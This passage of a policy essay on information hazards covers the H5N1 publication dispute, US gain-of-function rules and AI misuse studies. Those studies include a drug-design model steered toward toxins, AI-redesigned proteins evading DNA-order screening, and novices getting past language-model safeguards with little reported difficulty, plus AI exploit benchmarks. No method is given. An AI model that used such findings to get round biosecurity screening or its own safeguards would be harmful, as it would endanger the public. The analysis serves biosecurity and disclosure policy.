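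The argument about usefulness weakens the case for the December plan more than the argument about danger does. Redaction makes most sense when the details mainly help attackers and everyone else needs only the conclusion. If surveillance laboratories also need to know the mutations, redacting them removes part of the benefit of publishing.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They believed his modified viruses were transmissible and appeared as pathogenic as the original strain. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones had. Even if they did, existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They added that "excessive attention" to the laboratory mutations might distract surveillance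 teams from more important natural ones.

That last point is an argument about salience to defenders. Neither side listed a reason that dealt with what the bare conclusion might suggest to someone hostile. The twelve members and the six disagreed about how dangerous the details were, and the test they applied left little room to disagree about anything else. A board that asks only whether information is immediately enabling will approve every directional signal, however strong, because a bare conclusion never meets that standard.

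The board's full statement of principle was a little broader. It supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant near-term risk, or unless the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. The second exception might cover a conclusion in an extreme case, but the majority did not rely on it, and the short public statement, NSABB (2012), leaves it out.

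By March, the board could not have withheld the conclusion, because six months of news coverage had already made it public.

### Why redaction failed in practice

The official reasons for the reversal were that the danger looked smaller and the benefits larger. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp more bluntly that the members had found they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to the people who needed them and no agency was willing to do it.

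The board's findings support his account. Both the majority and the minority said such a mechanism was critically needed, and the board noted that building one raised complex questions, many of them legal. *Science* had made its cooperation conditional on a workable plan, so the December compromise could not go ahead without one. The need-to-know list would also have been awkward to draw up. H5N1 circulated in several parts of the world, and an American agency would have had to identify and vet public-health staff in those places, who were among the people best placed to use the details.

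The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript, which delayed publication and, according to Murdock and Koepsell, complicated the redaction option. Atlas pointed out that the United States could classify only its own research. It is also virtually impossible to control the spread of copies once somebody has written a manuscript.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. The dispute had delayed the details by some months, but the conclusion was already public.

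The board never found out whether withholding the details would have reduced misuse, because nobody built the managed access that redaction needed. The episode therefore doesn't show that redaction fails, though it is often taken as proof of that. If a trusted body with a vetted list of recipients had existed in 2011, the December plan might well have gone ahead. It would then have protected the method but left the directional signal just as strong.

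### What the controversy told potential misusers

Somebody hostile who followed the story from September 2011 to March 2012 would have learned, without reading either paper, that two separate teams had succeeded, so the result was unlikely to be a fluke. They would also have learned that experts with security clearances had then voted unanimously that the details were too dangerous to print, and that 39 influenza researchers had stopped their own experiments. These actions had drawbacks for the people who took them, which made them more convincing than an alarming quotation. The board also wrote in its public findings that both teams had used well-known techniques. This revealed no method, but it made the work sound easier, as the American warnings did for al-Zawahiri.

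The coverage also repeated the idea for months. The attempt at secrecy that followed the Malta talk probably added to the publicity, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A paper published in a virology journal without publicity would have revealed the same possibility to specialists and reached far fewer people outside the field.

Some of the early public claims were probably too strong. If the majority of the board was right in March, Fouchier went beyond what his revised paper supported when he described the virus as one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Holtcamp reports a consensus on the board that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, although six members clearly still thought Fouchier's paper dangerous. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that exactly what the experiments had demonstrated itself became controversial. Murdock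 and Koepsell suggest that scientists have a motive to use vivid language because visibility helps their careers. Fouchier may equally have meant to frighten governments into preparing. In either case, the stronger claims circulated for months before the authors clarified them, and people who saw only the early headlines would have overestimated both how feasible the idea was and how much could be gained from it.

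There is no good evidence that anyone acted on the signal. Epstein's history, written more than a decade later, mentions no attempt to misuse the papers or the idea behind them. This is weak reassurance, because it is a history of policy, not a survey of intelligence. A government that had taken an interest would have kept it secret, and al-Zawahiri's message came to light only by chance. The lack of evidence is equally consistent with nobody hostile noticing the signal and with some people noticing it but being unable to use it.

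The record of attacks favours the second explanation for non-state groups. Holtcamp cites Jonathan Suk and colleagues, who argue that simple methods such as contaminating food deserve more attention because the technical hurdles are much lower. The only known terrorist use of a biological agent in the United States that they could point to was an attack of this kind. A religious cult in Oregon carried it out in 1984, making 751 people ill and killing nobody. Groups like that gain little from learning that a difficult virological project is possible.

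The signal also reached people with no wish to do harm. The board expected that "these and other laboratories around the world" would consider further experiments of the same type. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that accidents during attempts to repeat the work had been a secondary concern of the board's in December. Laboratories can enter a promising field without the published method, and an accidental release could be as serious as a deliberate one. Considering only people who want to do harm therefore understates the hazard of the conclusion.

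### US rules from 2012 to 2024

The best-documented response to the papers was a long series of government policies. Dual-use specialists had complained for years that nobody considered misuse until a manuscript was ready, and the government now tried to identify risky research earlier.

It issued a general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second review. The policy applied to federally funded work with any of 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, that might produce any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. Epstein points out that it would have caught the ferret studies as proposals. If the risks seemed unmanageable, an agency could ask the researchers for voluntary redaction, classify the work or refuse to pay for it. This matters for directional signals because someone reviewing a proposal can prevent a finding from existing,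 whereas someone reviewing a manuscript can only decide how much of it to print. (A proposal can suggest a direction as well, but far fewer people read it.)

In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added a framework for experiments expected to make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that each project met seven criteria. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, so that researchers would create only dangers the world might face anyway. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. Another criterion was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. A project whose findings would need redacting was therefore a poor candidate for funding, which helped the department avoid another dispute like the one in 2012.

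These rules applied to research based on its funding, not on who conducted it. Fouchier said that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with European Union funding. Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research more than two years after the controversy.

In October 2014, a run of accidents at American government laboratories that year prompted the White House to pause funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic or transmissible in mammals. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox, though none of these accidents involved enhanced viruses. The White House called the paused work "gain-of-function" research. Biologists also use that phrase for any change that gives an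 organism a new property, harmless or not, and the ambiguity has confused the debate ever since.

Guidance from January 2017 set out how departments could lift the pause. It defined the research by the pathogen an experiment would produce, not by a list of starting organisms. Results were to be "responsibly communicated", whereas the wording in the 2013 framework was "broadly shared". The health department adopted a matching framework that December and resumed funding.

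Officials then reviewed very few projects under the framework. Epstein counts four in about seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that the framework might cover. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of this research, and finds neither explanation reassuring.

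The 2024 policy merged the separate rules, removed exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research, and dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein finds the omission hard to explain. Without the principle, researchers could argue that gaining basic knowledge justified creating a pathogen that would otherwise probably never exist. Such a study would be an especially bad source of directional signals, because it would draw attention to a danger that defenders had no other reason to prepare for.

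### The 2025 order and the position in late 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month an executive order from President Trump suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a replacement policy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the new rules, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

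The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026. Its seven prohibited outcomes closely match the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but it covers any biological agent instead of a fixed list, and the government now refuses to fund what it previously reviewed. The ferret experiments would probably fall under the ban, since they made a virus more transmissible and the board thought the results could endanger public health. A single independent body will review projects that only might produce a prohibited outcome. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

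The U.S. Government policy directs investigators to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify their own proposals. The policy does not explain these terms, but they are broad enough to include a directional signal. Its provisions on publication are less strict than its reputation suggests. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work. Journals still largely decide what to print, the decision that caused so much trouble in 2011.

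In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Scientists were more divided. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of those supporters, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网, while the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall saw it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hinder responses to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

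NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave funding agencies 120 days to write guidance. That period ended on 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to watch for agency guidance. The projects that the NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until it sets its own requirements. The ban does not cover privately funded research. Extending it to that research would take further legal action, which an interagency group is due to explore.

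## AI papers that showed a misuse was possible

Since 2022, three research teams working with AI have published their conclusions but held back details, roughly as the American advisory board wanted for the H5N1 papers in December 2011. One team reported that drug-design software could generate poisons, another that AI-designed proteins could slip past the checks on DNA orders, and a third that language models helped novices with hard biology problems. All three said they wanted to warn people who could do something about it. Whether the warnings were worth the risk of pointing others toward the misuse depends a good deal on whom the teams told first.

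### A drug-design model turned towards poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, looks for drugs for rare diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, in 2020 a Swiss government institute called Spiez Laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules, but for the talk Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins made it favour them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including a nerve agent and other known chemical weapons. The software predicted that many of the unfamiliar molecules would be even more toxic.

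Nobody made or tested any of the molecules on the list, and the researchers did not look into whether anyone could make the new ones. The presence of known weapons suggests that the software was searching in the right region, but it reveals little about the thousands of new molecules. The team showed that an ordinary commercial tool could be turned to harmful use quickly and cheaply.

Urbina and Ekins wrote up the result with two specialists in dual-use research, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as a short commentary in March 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a later talk, Ekins recalls that the team censored the text itself, that Spiez Laboratory approved it before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then removed more. Reviewers could see details of the approach that were withheld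 from readers.

After five months in which the editors took great care over the details, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the team. According to Ekins in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the team found out when blogs picked it up, and the journal then made the article free to read for a month to make up for the error. The free access gave the article's conclusion a larger audience.

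Urbina told The Verge that the team had debated whether to publish. They had found no discussion of the possibility in the literature, and they "didn't want to give the idea to bad actors". They decided that some adversary was probably already thinking about it, or would later, and that it was better to get ahead of it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies.

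In the same interview, Urbina said he would be vague because he had been told to withhold specifics. He then said it would be "fairly easy" for someone to replicate the work, although they would need some expertise and would still have to get a molecule made. A hostile searcher would weigh how hard the work is to replicate, among other things, and no cut to the article could have kept Urbina's assessment out of an interview.

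Critics mostly thought the danger was overstated. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who raised the tacit-knowledge objection described earlier, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature. But Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, said that generating so many candidates so fast could still speed up somebody's work. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* complained of "doomsday headlines" that ignored the many steps between a design and a usable chemical.

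The sharpest critic was von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*. He argued that almost anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew that such software could be reversed, and that attackers have little use for new nerve agents because existing ones are lethal enough. He thought the real harm would come from publicity, which might lead to rules that hold back science without making anyone safer.

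The claim that everyone knew is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Urbina and his co-authors wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", although they had spent decades using computers to design drugs. Urbina did say that the possibility was very easy to see once the invitation made them think about it, so von Csefalvay may be right that most of his colleagues would have seen it too, if asked. But an idea that specialists see only when somebody asks about it is a typical attention hazard. Here, the question came from an institute that works on protection against chemical weapons.

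His point about motive is stronger. If a new agent gives an attacker almost no advantage over an old one, success has little value, and the attacker has little reason to act on even a very clear signal.

Some people did respond to the signal. Ekins writes that strangers emailed to ask for the molecules, and that the company would never share them. He doesn't say who they were, and most were probably just curious, but the emails show that announcing a withheld list makes some readers want it. Officials also responded. Ekins's slides list contact with the White House the month the paper was published, a talk that June to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, and a phone call from the FBI. On a later slide, he credits publication with more engagement on dual use, then asks, "should it have even happened?"

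Ekins also thinks the article would have received less attention at another time. It came out shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, when people were worried about chemical weapons. Even an editor who had judged the manuscript's content perfectly months earlier could not have predicted how much attention it would get.

### AI-designed proteins and the checks on DNA orders

Most companies that make DNA to order for laboratories use software to compare each order with known sequences from toxins and pathogens before shipping it. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software would miss it. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions, and that software patches greatly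 improved detection. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), virtually all the redesigned sequences passed the original checks, and the patched software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous ones.

The team told defenders long before it told the public. Horvitz and Wittmann wrote a first report for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, arrived with a copy and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." They then borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find an unknown flaw in a program, called a zero-day, keep it confidential until the maker has fixed it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, and delayed public disclosure until the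 patches were in wide use. A preprint followed in December 2024 (the date given on a Microsoft podcast page), and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

The team had to decide who could safely know about the experiment. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts their reasoning that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat it within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Jake Beal, whose group at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This reasoning is sound for people who have already thought of the experiment, but less convincing for the skilled outsider in the earlier table, who could repeat the work in hours and lacks only the idea, which hearing about the experiment would supply.

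*Science* rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had cut details to keep bad actors from replicating it. The cuts made the paper safer but less scientific, so the team turned to a form of managed access.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the withheld data and code. The team sorted this material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the software itself. Researchers who request access give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Those approved sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The scheme has rules for declassifying material once the risk subsides, and for transferring the collection to another trusted organisation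 if IBBIS can no longer maintain it. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running.

Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The H5N1 plan failed because there was no such scheme. This time the researchers brought *Science* a willing custodian and the money to pay for it. The conclusion still became public, as it would have under the H5N1 plan.

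Outside reactions were mixed. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, dismissed the test as "weak", while Dean Ball, a think-tank fellow, thought it showed an urgent need for better screening with reliable enforcement. The site adds that Microsoft did not disclose which toxins it had altered, although Microsoft's own articles name one of them. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' reactions for journalists, an expert welcomed the early recognition of the problem but said that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has created yet will be a harder one.

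The original study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knew how many of the redesigned proteins would have been toxic. The most useful check came from a follow-up by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, including Horvitz. They found that redesigned proteins with a predicted structure similar to the original did not necessarily keep its activity. They concluded that AI tools cannot yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both works and evades screening, and that checking the results takes a lot of time, skill and money.

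The first paper had therefore sent a stronger signal than the danger justified. A hostile reader who saw only the October headlines would have overestimated the chance of success, while one who also read the follow-up would have lowered the estimate again. Publishing a disappointing result can make an avenue look worse, which is a reason to give such results as much publicity as the alarming ones. (The word "yet" limits the reassurance, since the tools are improving.)

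Telling defenders first also changed what the paper signalled, which redaction could not have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's chance of getting a redesigned sequence past the check was 90 per cent before the patch and 5 per cent after it. Publishing after the patch drew as much attention as publishing before it would have, but to a method much less likely to work at that step. However, a patch works only where a company has installed it, and no single patch removes the more general idea the paper conveys, that AI design tools can get ahead of screening software.

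### Novices with language models

The novice study from February 2026 reported a general capability that no company could fix with a software update. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people in two groups. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long computing task, either with or without models. The questions came from eight sets of difficult biology problems.

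The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it makes the effect sound slightly larger than it was. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On one virology test, novices scored 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them, while experts scored 22 per cent. The experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison does not show that the novices were generally as capable as experts. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help.

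The study has other limits. Much of it relies on the ten people who answered the written questions, and some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. All participants knew whether they had access to a model. The models dated from 2025, and developers were already replacing them by the time the paper came out.

Zhang and colleagues go beyond their data when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Written answers are poor evidence of tacit knowledge, and they call the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question. A reader who concludes from the headline that laboratory skill no longer matters will be mistaken, and may be confident in that mistake. Participants who used models reported more confidence, but even those who said they were 100 per cent sure were right only about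 45 per cent of the time.

In one of the eight problem sets, everyone received the key published paper for the task, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. People without models averaged 58 per cent and people with them averaged 53, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper meant participants had to read the literature rather than search it. If they are right, the models helped novices on other problem sets partly by showing them where to look, which a person could have done by naming the right paper. This evidence is only suggestive, because no group worked without the paper, part of the instructions was accidentally missing, and the models sometimes refused to help.

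In the paper's impact statement, Zhang and colleagues call the work a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard but defend publishing it under a principle called "informed openness". They argue that concealing the evidence would hide a fast-changing risk and slow the development of rules, training and access controls.

They left out the procedures but reported how well the models' safeguards worked. Of the participants who had models, 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The abstract puts this more strongly, saying that participants reported little difficulty, but not mentioning a difficulty is different from reporting that there was little. Developers needed to know about this weakness, but the finding also encourages anyone who had assumed the models would refuse. A novice could already have discovered the weakness by trying for a few minutes,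 so the finding mainly affects people who had never tried.

### Why capability evaluations send signals

Developers run similar tests on their own models and report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model's release. The results have to state which model can do what, and how well. A regulator needs that information to act, and a hostile searcher would want it when choosing a tool. Making a result too vague to help the searcher would also make it too vague for the regulator. The drug-discovery team published a signal as a by-product of giving a warning, but an evaluator's main purpose is to report this kind of information.

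*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of the problem. It describes four kinds of hazardous information that come out of testing for dangerous capabilities: the results, the test datasets, the techniques for drawing a capability out of a model, and any models that researchers have trained to be dangerous. A developer can withhold the datasets, techniques and models and still publish something useful, but withholding the results leaves very little to publish. Shevlane and colleagues warn that results could "spur investment in new weapons programmes", and compare them with the knowledge in the 1940s that a nuclear bomb was possible.

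They also want some evaluations to be understandable to people with little technical knowledge, and recommend "engaging presentation" of worrying capabilities to policymakers and the public. Following both pieces of advice at once is hard. A demonstration vivid enough to persuade a legislator will also persuade others who see it, and a policymaker who gets only a cautious summary may not be persuaded.

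One compromise is to report only whether a model has passed a threshold. Shevlane and colleagues suggest this for reports between rival developers, mainly so that companies don't rush when they learn that a competitor is ahead. It could also limit what someone looking for a model to misuse learns. Suppose four models score 10, 12, 15 and 40 on some dangerous task. A table of scores would show which one to use, but a statement that none has reached 50 would not. With a threshold of 30, though, the report would identify the fourth model. A threshold therefore hides the ranking only until a model crosses it, which is also when the public most needs to know.

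A developer's response to a result also affects the signal. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic, in trials for its May 2025 system card, found that its model Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons. This contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Announcing the safeguards almost unavoidably suggested the reason for them. But a reader who learns that the model is capable also learns that it is harder to misuse, much as a reader of the DNA-screening paper learns of the flaw and the patch together. The novice study pooled several developers' models, so a searcher learns less from it about which one to choose, but its researchers could not add safeguards to any of them.

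### Do these papers warn more than they guide?

Comparing publication with telling the relevant defenders in private is fairer than comparing it with saying nothing, as people who defend such papers usually do. The result differs among the three papers. In the DNA-screening case, most of the protection came from patches that companies installed before the public knew there was a problem, which counts in favour of private disclosure. Publication has to be justified by what it added later, such as reaching companies outside the original group, letting other researchers check and extend the work, and putting pressure on governments.

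The experts at the Spiez conference had also heard the drug-discovery result before the article appeared. Publication extended the warning to the White House and many other officials, but there was no patch to install, and it is hard to point to anything that became safer as a result. The case for immediate publication is strongest for the novice study, because its warning applies to every developer of capable models and to the governments that might regulate them. That group is too large to brief privately, and a developer can ignore a private warning more easily than a public one.

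All three papers plausibly warn defenders more than they guide attackers, but current evidence doesn't prove this for any of them. The effect on defenders is easier to measure. DNA companies could record how many of them installed a patch only after the October 2025 paper, and AI developers could say which safeguards they changed because of the novice study. If nearly all the changes came before publication, or if there were no changes, the case for publishing would be weaker.

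Attackers don't report what they have read, but they may leave evidence. IBBIS could publish how many requests for the withheld material it refuses, and why. DNA companies could compare suspicious orders before and after a paper comes out, and AI developers could do the same with questions to their models. A rise would be hard to interpret, since journalists and students also ask about whatever is in the news. The absence of a rise would be more informative, because it would suggest that the paper had led few people of any kind to pursue the subject, at least through that company's service.

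Ekins and von Csefalvay disagree about whether everybody already knew, and researchers could test that question before publishing a paper. They could ask 50 competent scientists from neighbouring fields a general question about misuse and count how many come up with the idea in the manuscript. If 40 do, publishing it adds little, but if only two do, it may add a lot. However, the survey would prompt 50 people to think about misuse who might never have done so, as the Spiez invitation prompted Ekins. Asking cleared defence scientists would avoid that, but they think about misuse for a living, so their answers would reveal little about what an outsider would have missed.

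## How quickly others follow once a result is known to be possible

AI research is a good place to measure how soon scientists can produce a result after learning that somebody else has, because laboratories announce their results on known dates and their rivals usually announce the copies too. Asking scientists which misuses come to mind could show whether an idea is obvious, but not how soon they could match a known result.

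The lag between a result and its first copy is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much time the announcement saved a rival. If a rival copies a result after seven months and would have reached it in nine without hearing of it, the lag is seven months but the time saved is only two. How long the rival would have taken without the announcement is always a guess. The announcement is also rarely the rival's only help, since the rival may already have been working on the same idea, heard rumours, or read the method in a paper.

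### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It then released increasingly large versions, and the full one in November. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that many prominent researchers were very critical, and that one of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

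Others copied GPT-2 quickly. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy in June, though it turned out weaker than the original. In August, six months after OpenAI's announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model of the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They had far more to work from than the knowledge that such a model was possible. OpenAI had published a paper describing the model's design and how it had gathered the training text, and it had released a small working version. The six months therefore measure how long two capable people needed to rebuild a withheld model from a public description. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that even a short delay can make a substantial difference if defenders use the time.

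OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how similar models spread. By his count, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first to openly release an equally good model, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

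To estimate how much of this GPT-3 had caused, Cottier first worked out when experts would have expected such a model, using three estimates. The average trend in training compute gave a date of June 2022, 25 months after the real one. But models that used ten times as much compute as the trend were common, and allowing for that moved the expected date to July 2020, 2 months after the real one. A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent, which gives 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 17.

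The trend contributes 7.5 of the 10.9 months. Cottier thinks the date it gives is probably too late, because it follows average models rather than the most expensive ones. The other two estimates average about 5 months.

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. The interval is wide partly because of parallel work. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the people behind Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 did add "an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether the acceleration came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge.

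Cottier observes that excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply only when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter. The paper, published earlier, had already shown that the model worked, so much of the demonstrations' effect was to draw attention to it. Among the factors that sped up efforts to follow GPT-3 but weren't strictly necessary, Cottier ranks publicity about its capabilities first.

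Cottier's figures also suggest that building the copy took only a small part of the 23 months, since Meta's project lasted 78 days. He considers access to computing power the largest obstacle for followers and expertise in training large models the second largest. He estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, OPT-175B would have arrived about two weeks sooner, and a smaller model by EleutherAI, a less experienced volunteer group, about two months sooner. If these guesses are roughly right, the news that GPT-3 worked sped up the leading laboratories by months, while the code would have sped up Meta by only weeks.

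Falling costs alone may explain some of the lag. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about 12 million dollars for GPT-3 and 1.7 million for OPT-175B. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, the computing needed for a given result would fall nearly sevenfold in 23 months. Even a laboratory that had never heard of GPT-3 would have found such a model much cheaper to train by 2022.

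### o1 and the gap since then

OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, comes closer to showing only that a result is possible. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent on reasoning. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the full reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining the training.

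DeepSeek almost certainly had much of the work under way before o1 appeared, because ten weeks is too short to have done it all. In February 2024 it had published the learning method it later used for R1, and press reports about a secret reasoning project at OpenAI had circulated since late 2023. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, which DeepSeek denies having done deliberately. Most likely, o1 confirmed a direction that DeepSeek was already exploring and gave it a reason to put more people and computing into it. How much time this saved is unknown.

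R1's release made the method public, and others followed even faster. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced some of R1's behaviour in a small model playing a simple number game. This was much easier than reproducing R1 itself, so the two lags are not directly comparable.

By late 2026 the gap between leading and following models depended heavily on the task. Security tests show this well because they have clear pass marks. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested in *ExploitGym* how many of 898 software flaws AI agents could turn into working attacks, known as exploits. In May the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, exploited 157, and one running the Chinese model GLM-5.1 exploited 4. In November Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks in *CyberBinGym*. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the flaw in 88 and exploited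 20. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came fairly close at finding flaws, with 64, but exploited none.

Giving a weaker model more turns can close some of the distance to a stronger one. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with openly released weights, scored 67.0 per cent on a set of exploitation tasks where GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6. GPT-5.5 was already among the strongest models in May, so the follower took roughly half a year to catch up on these tasks. It also needed changes to the software around it and up to 2,000 turns per attempt, against 300 for GPT-5.5. When it could end its attempts early, it scored 32.4. A follower of this kind may take months to match a stronger model's results, and longer to match them with as little compute.

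### Tests with and without a hint

Security researchers can test how much a hint helps by giving an AI agent the same flaw twice, once with the hint and once without. No such test is possible for the GPT-3 paper, because nobody can rerun 2020 without it. *xOffense* (2025) describes an early comparison of this kind, which Fang and colleagues made in 2024 with 15 publicly known flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, and its agents had to show a flaw was real by triggering it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report, and gave each agent up to three attempts. Wijayadi and colleagues compared agents that had only a flawed program with agents that also had the repaired version.

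| Test | Model | Success with least information | Success with more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, as told in *xOffense* (15 flaws) | GPT-4 | 7% | 87%, with a description of the flaw |
| *CyberGym* (1,507 flaws) | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4%, with a description of the flaw |
| *BountyBench* (40 flaws) | Eight agents, various models | 0–12.5% | 32.5–67.5%, with the full report |
| *CyberBinGym* (20 flaws) | GPT-5.6 | 10% | 25%, with the repaired program |

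Success means something different in each row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. More information helped in every row, but some of the evidence is weak. The counts in the first row are 1 flaw and 13. In the last row they are 2 and 5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In the largest test, the 3.5 per cent success rate without a description understates what the agent could do unaided, because it might find a different flaw, which would not count as a success. The gain from a description also looks smaller for flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Of 142 such flaws, the agent reproduced 5 without a description and 8 with one.

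These hints contain much more than a direction, which is a bigger problem for the present question. Much of what they contain is what Bostrom calls data. The descriptions in *CyberGym* have a median length of only 24 words, but they give the approximate location, type and cause of the flaw. The full reports in *BountyBench* came with a test for success and any other information the exploit needed.

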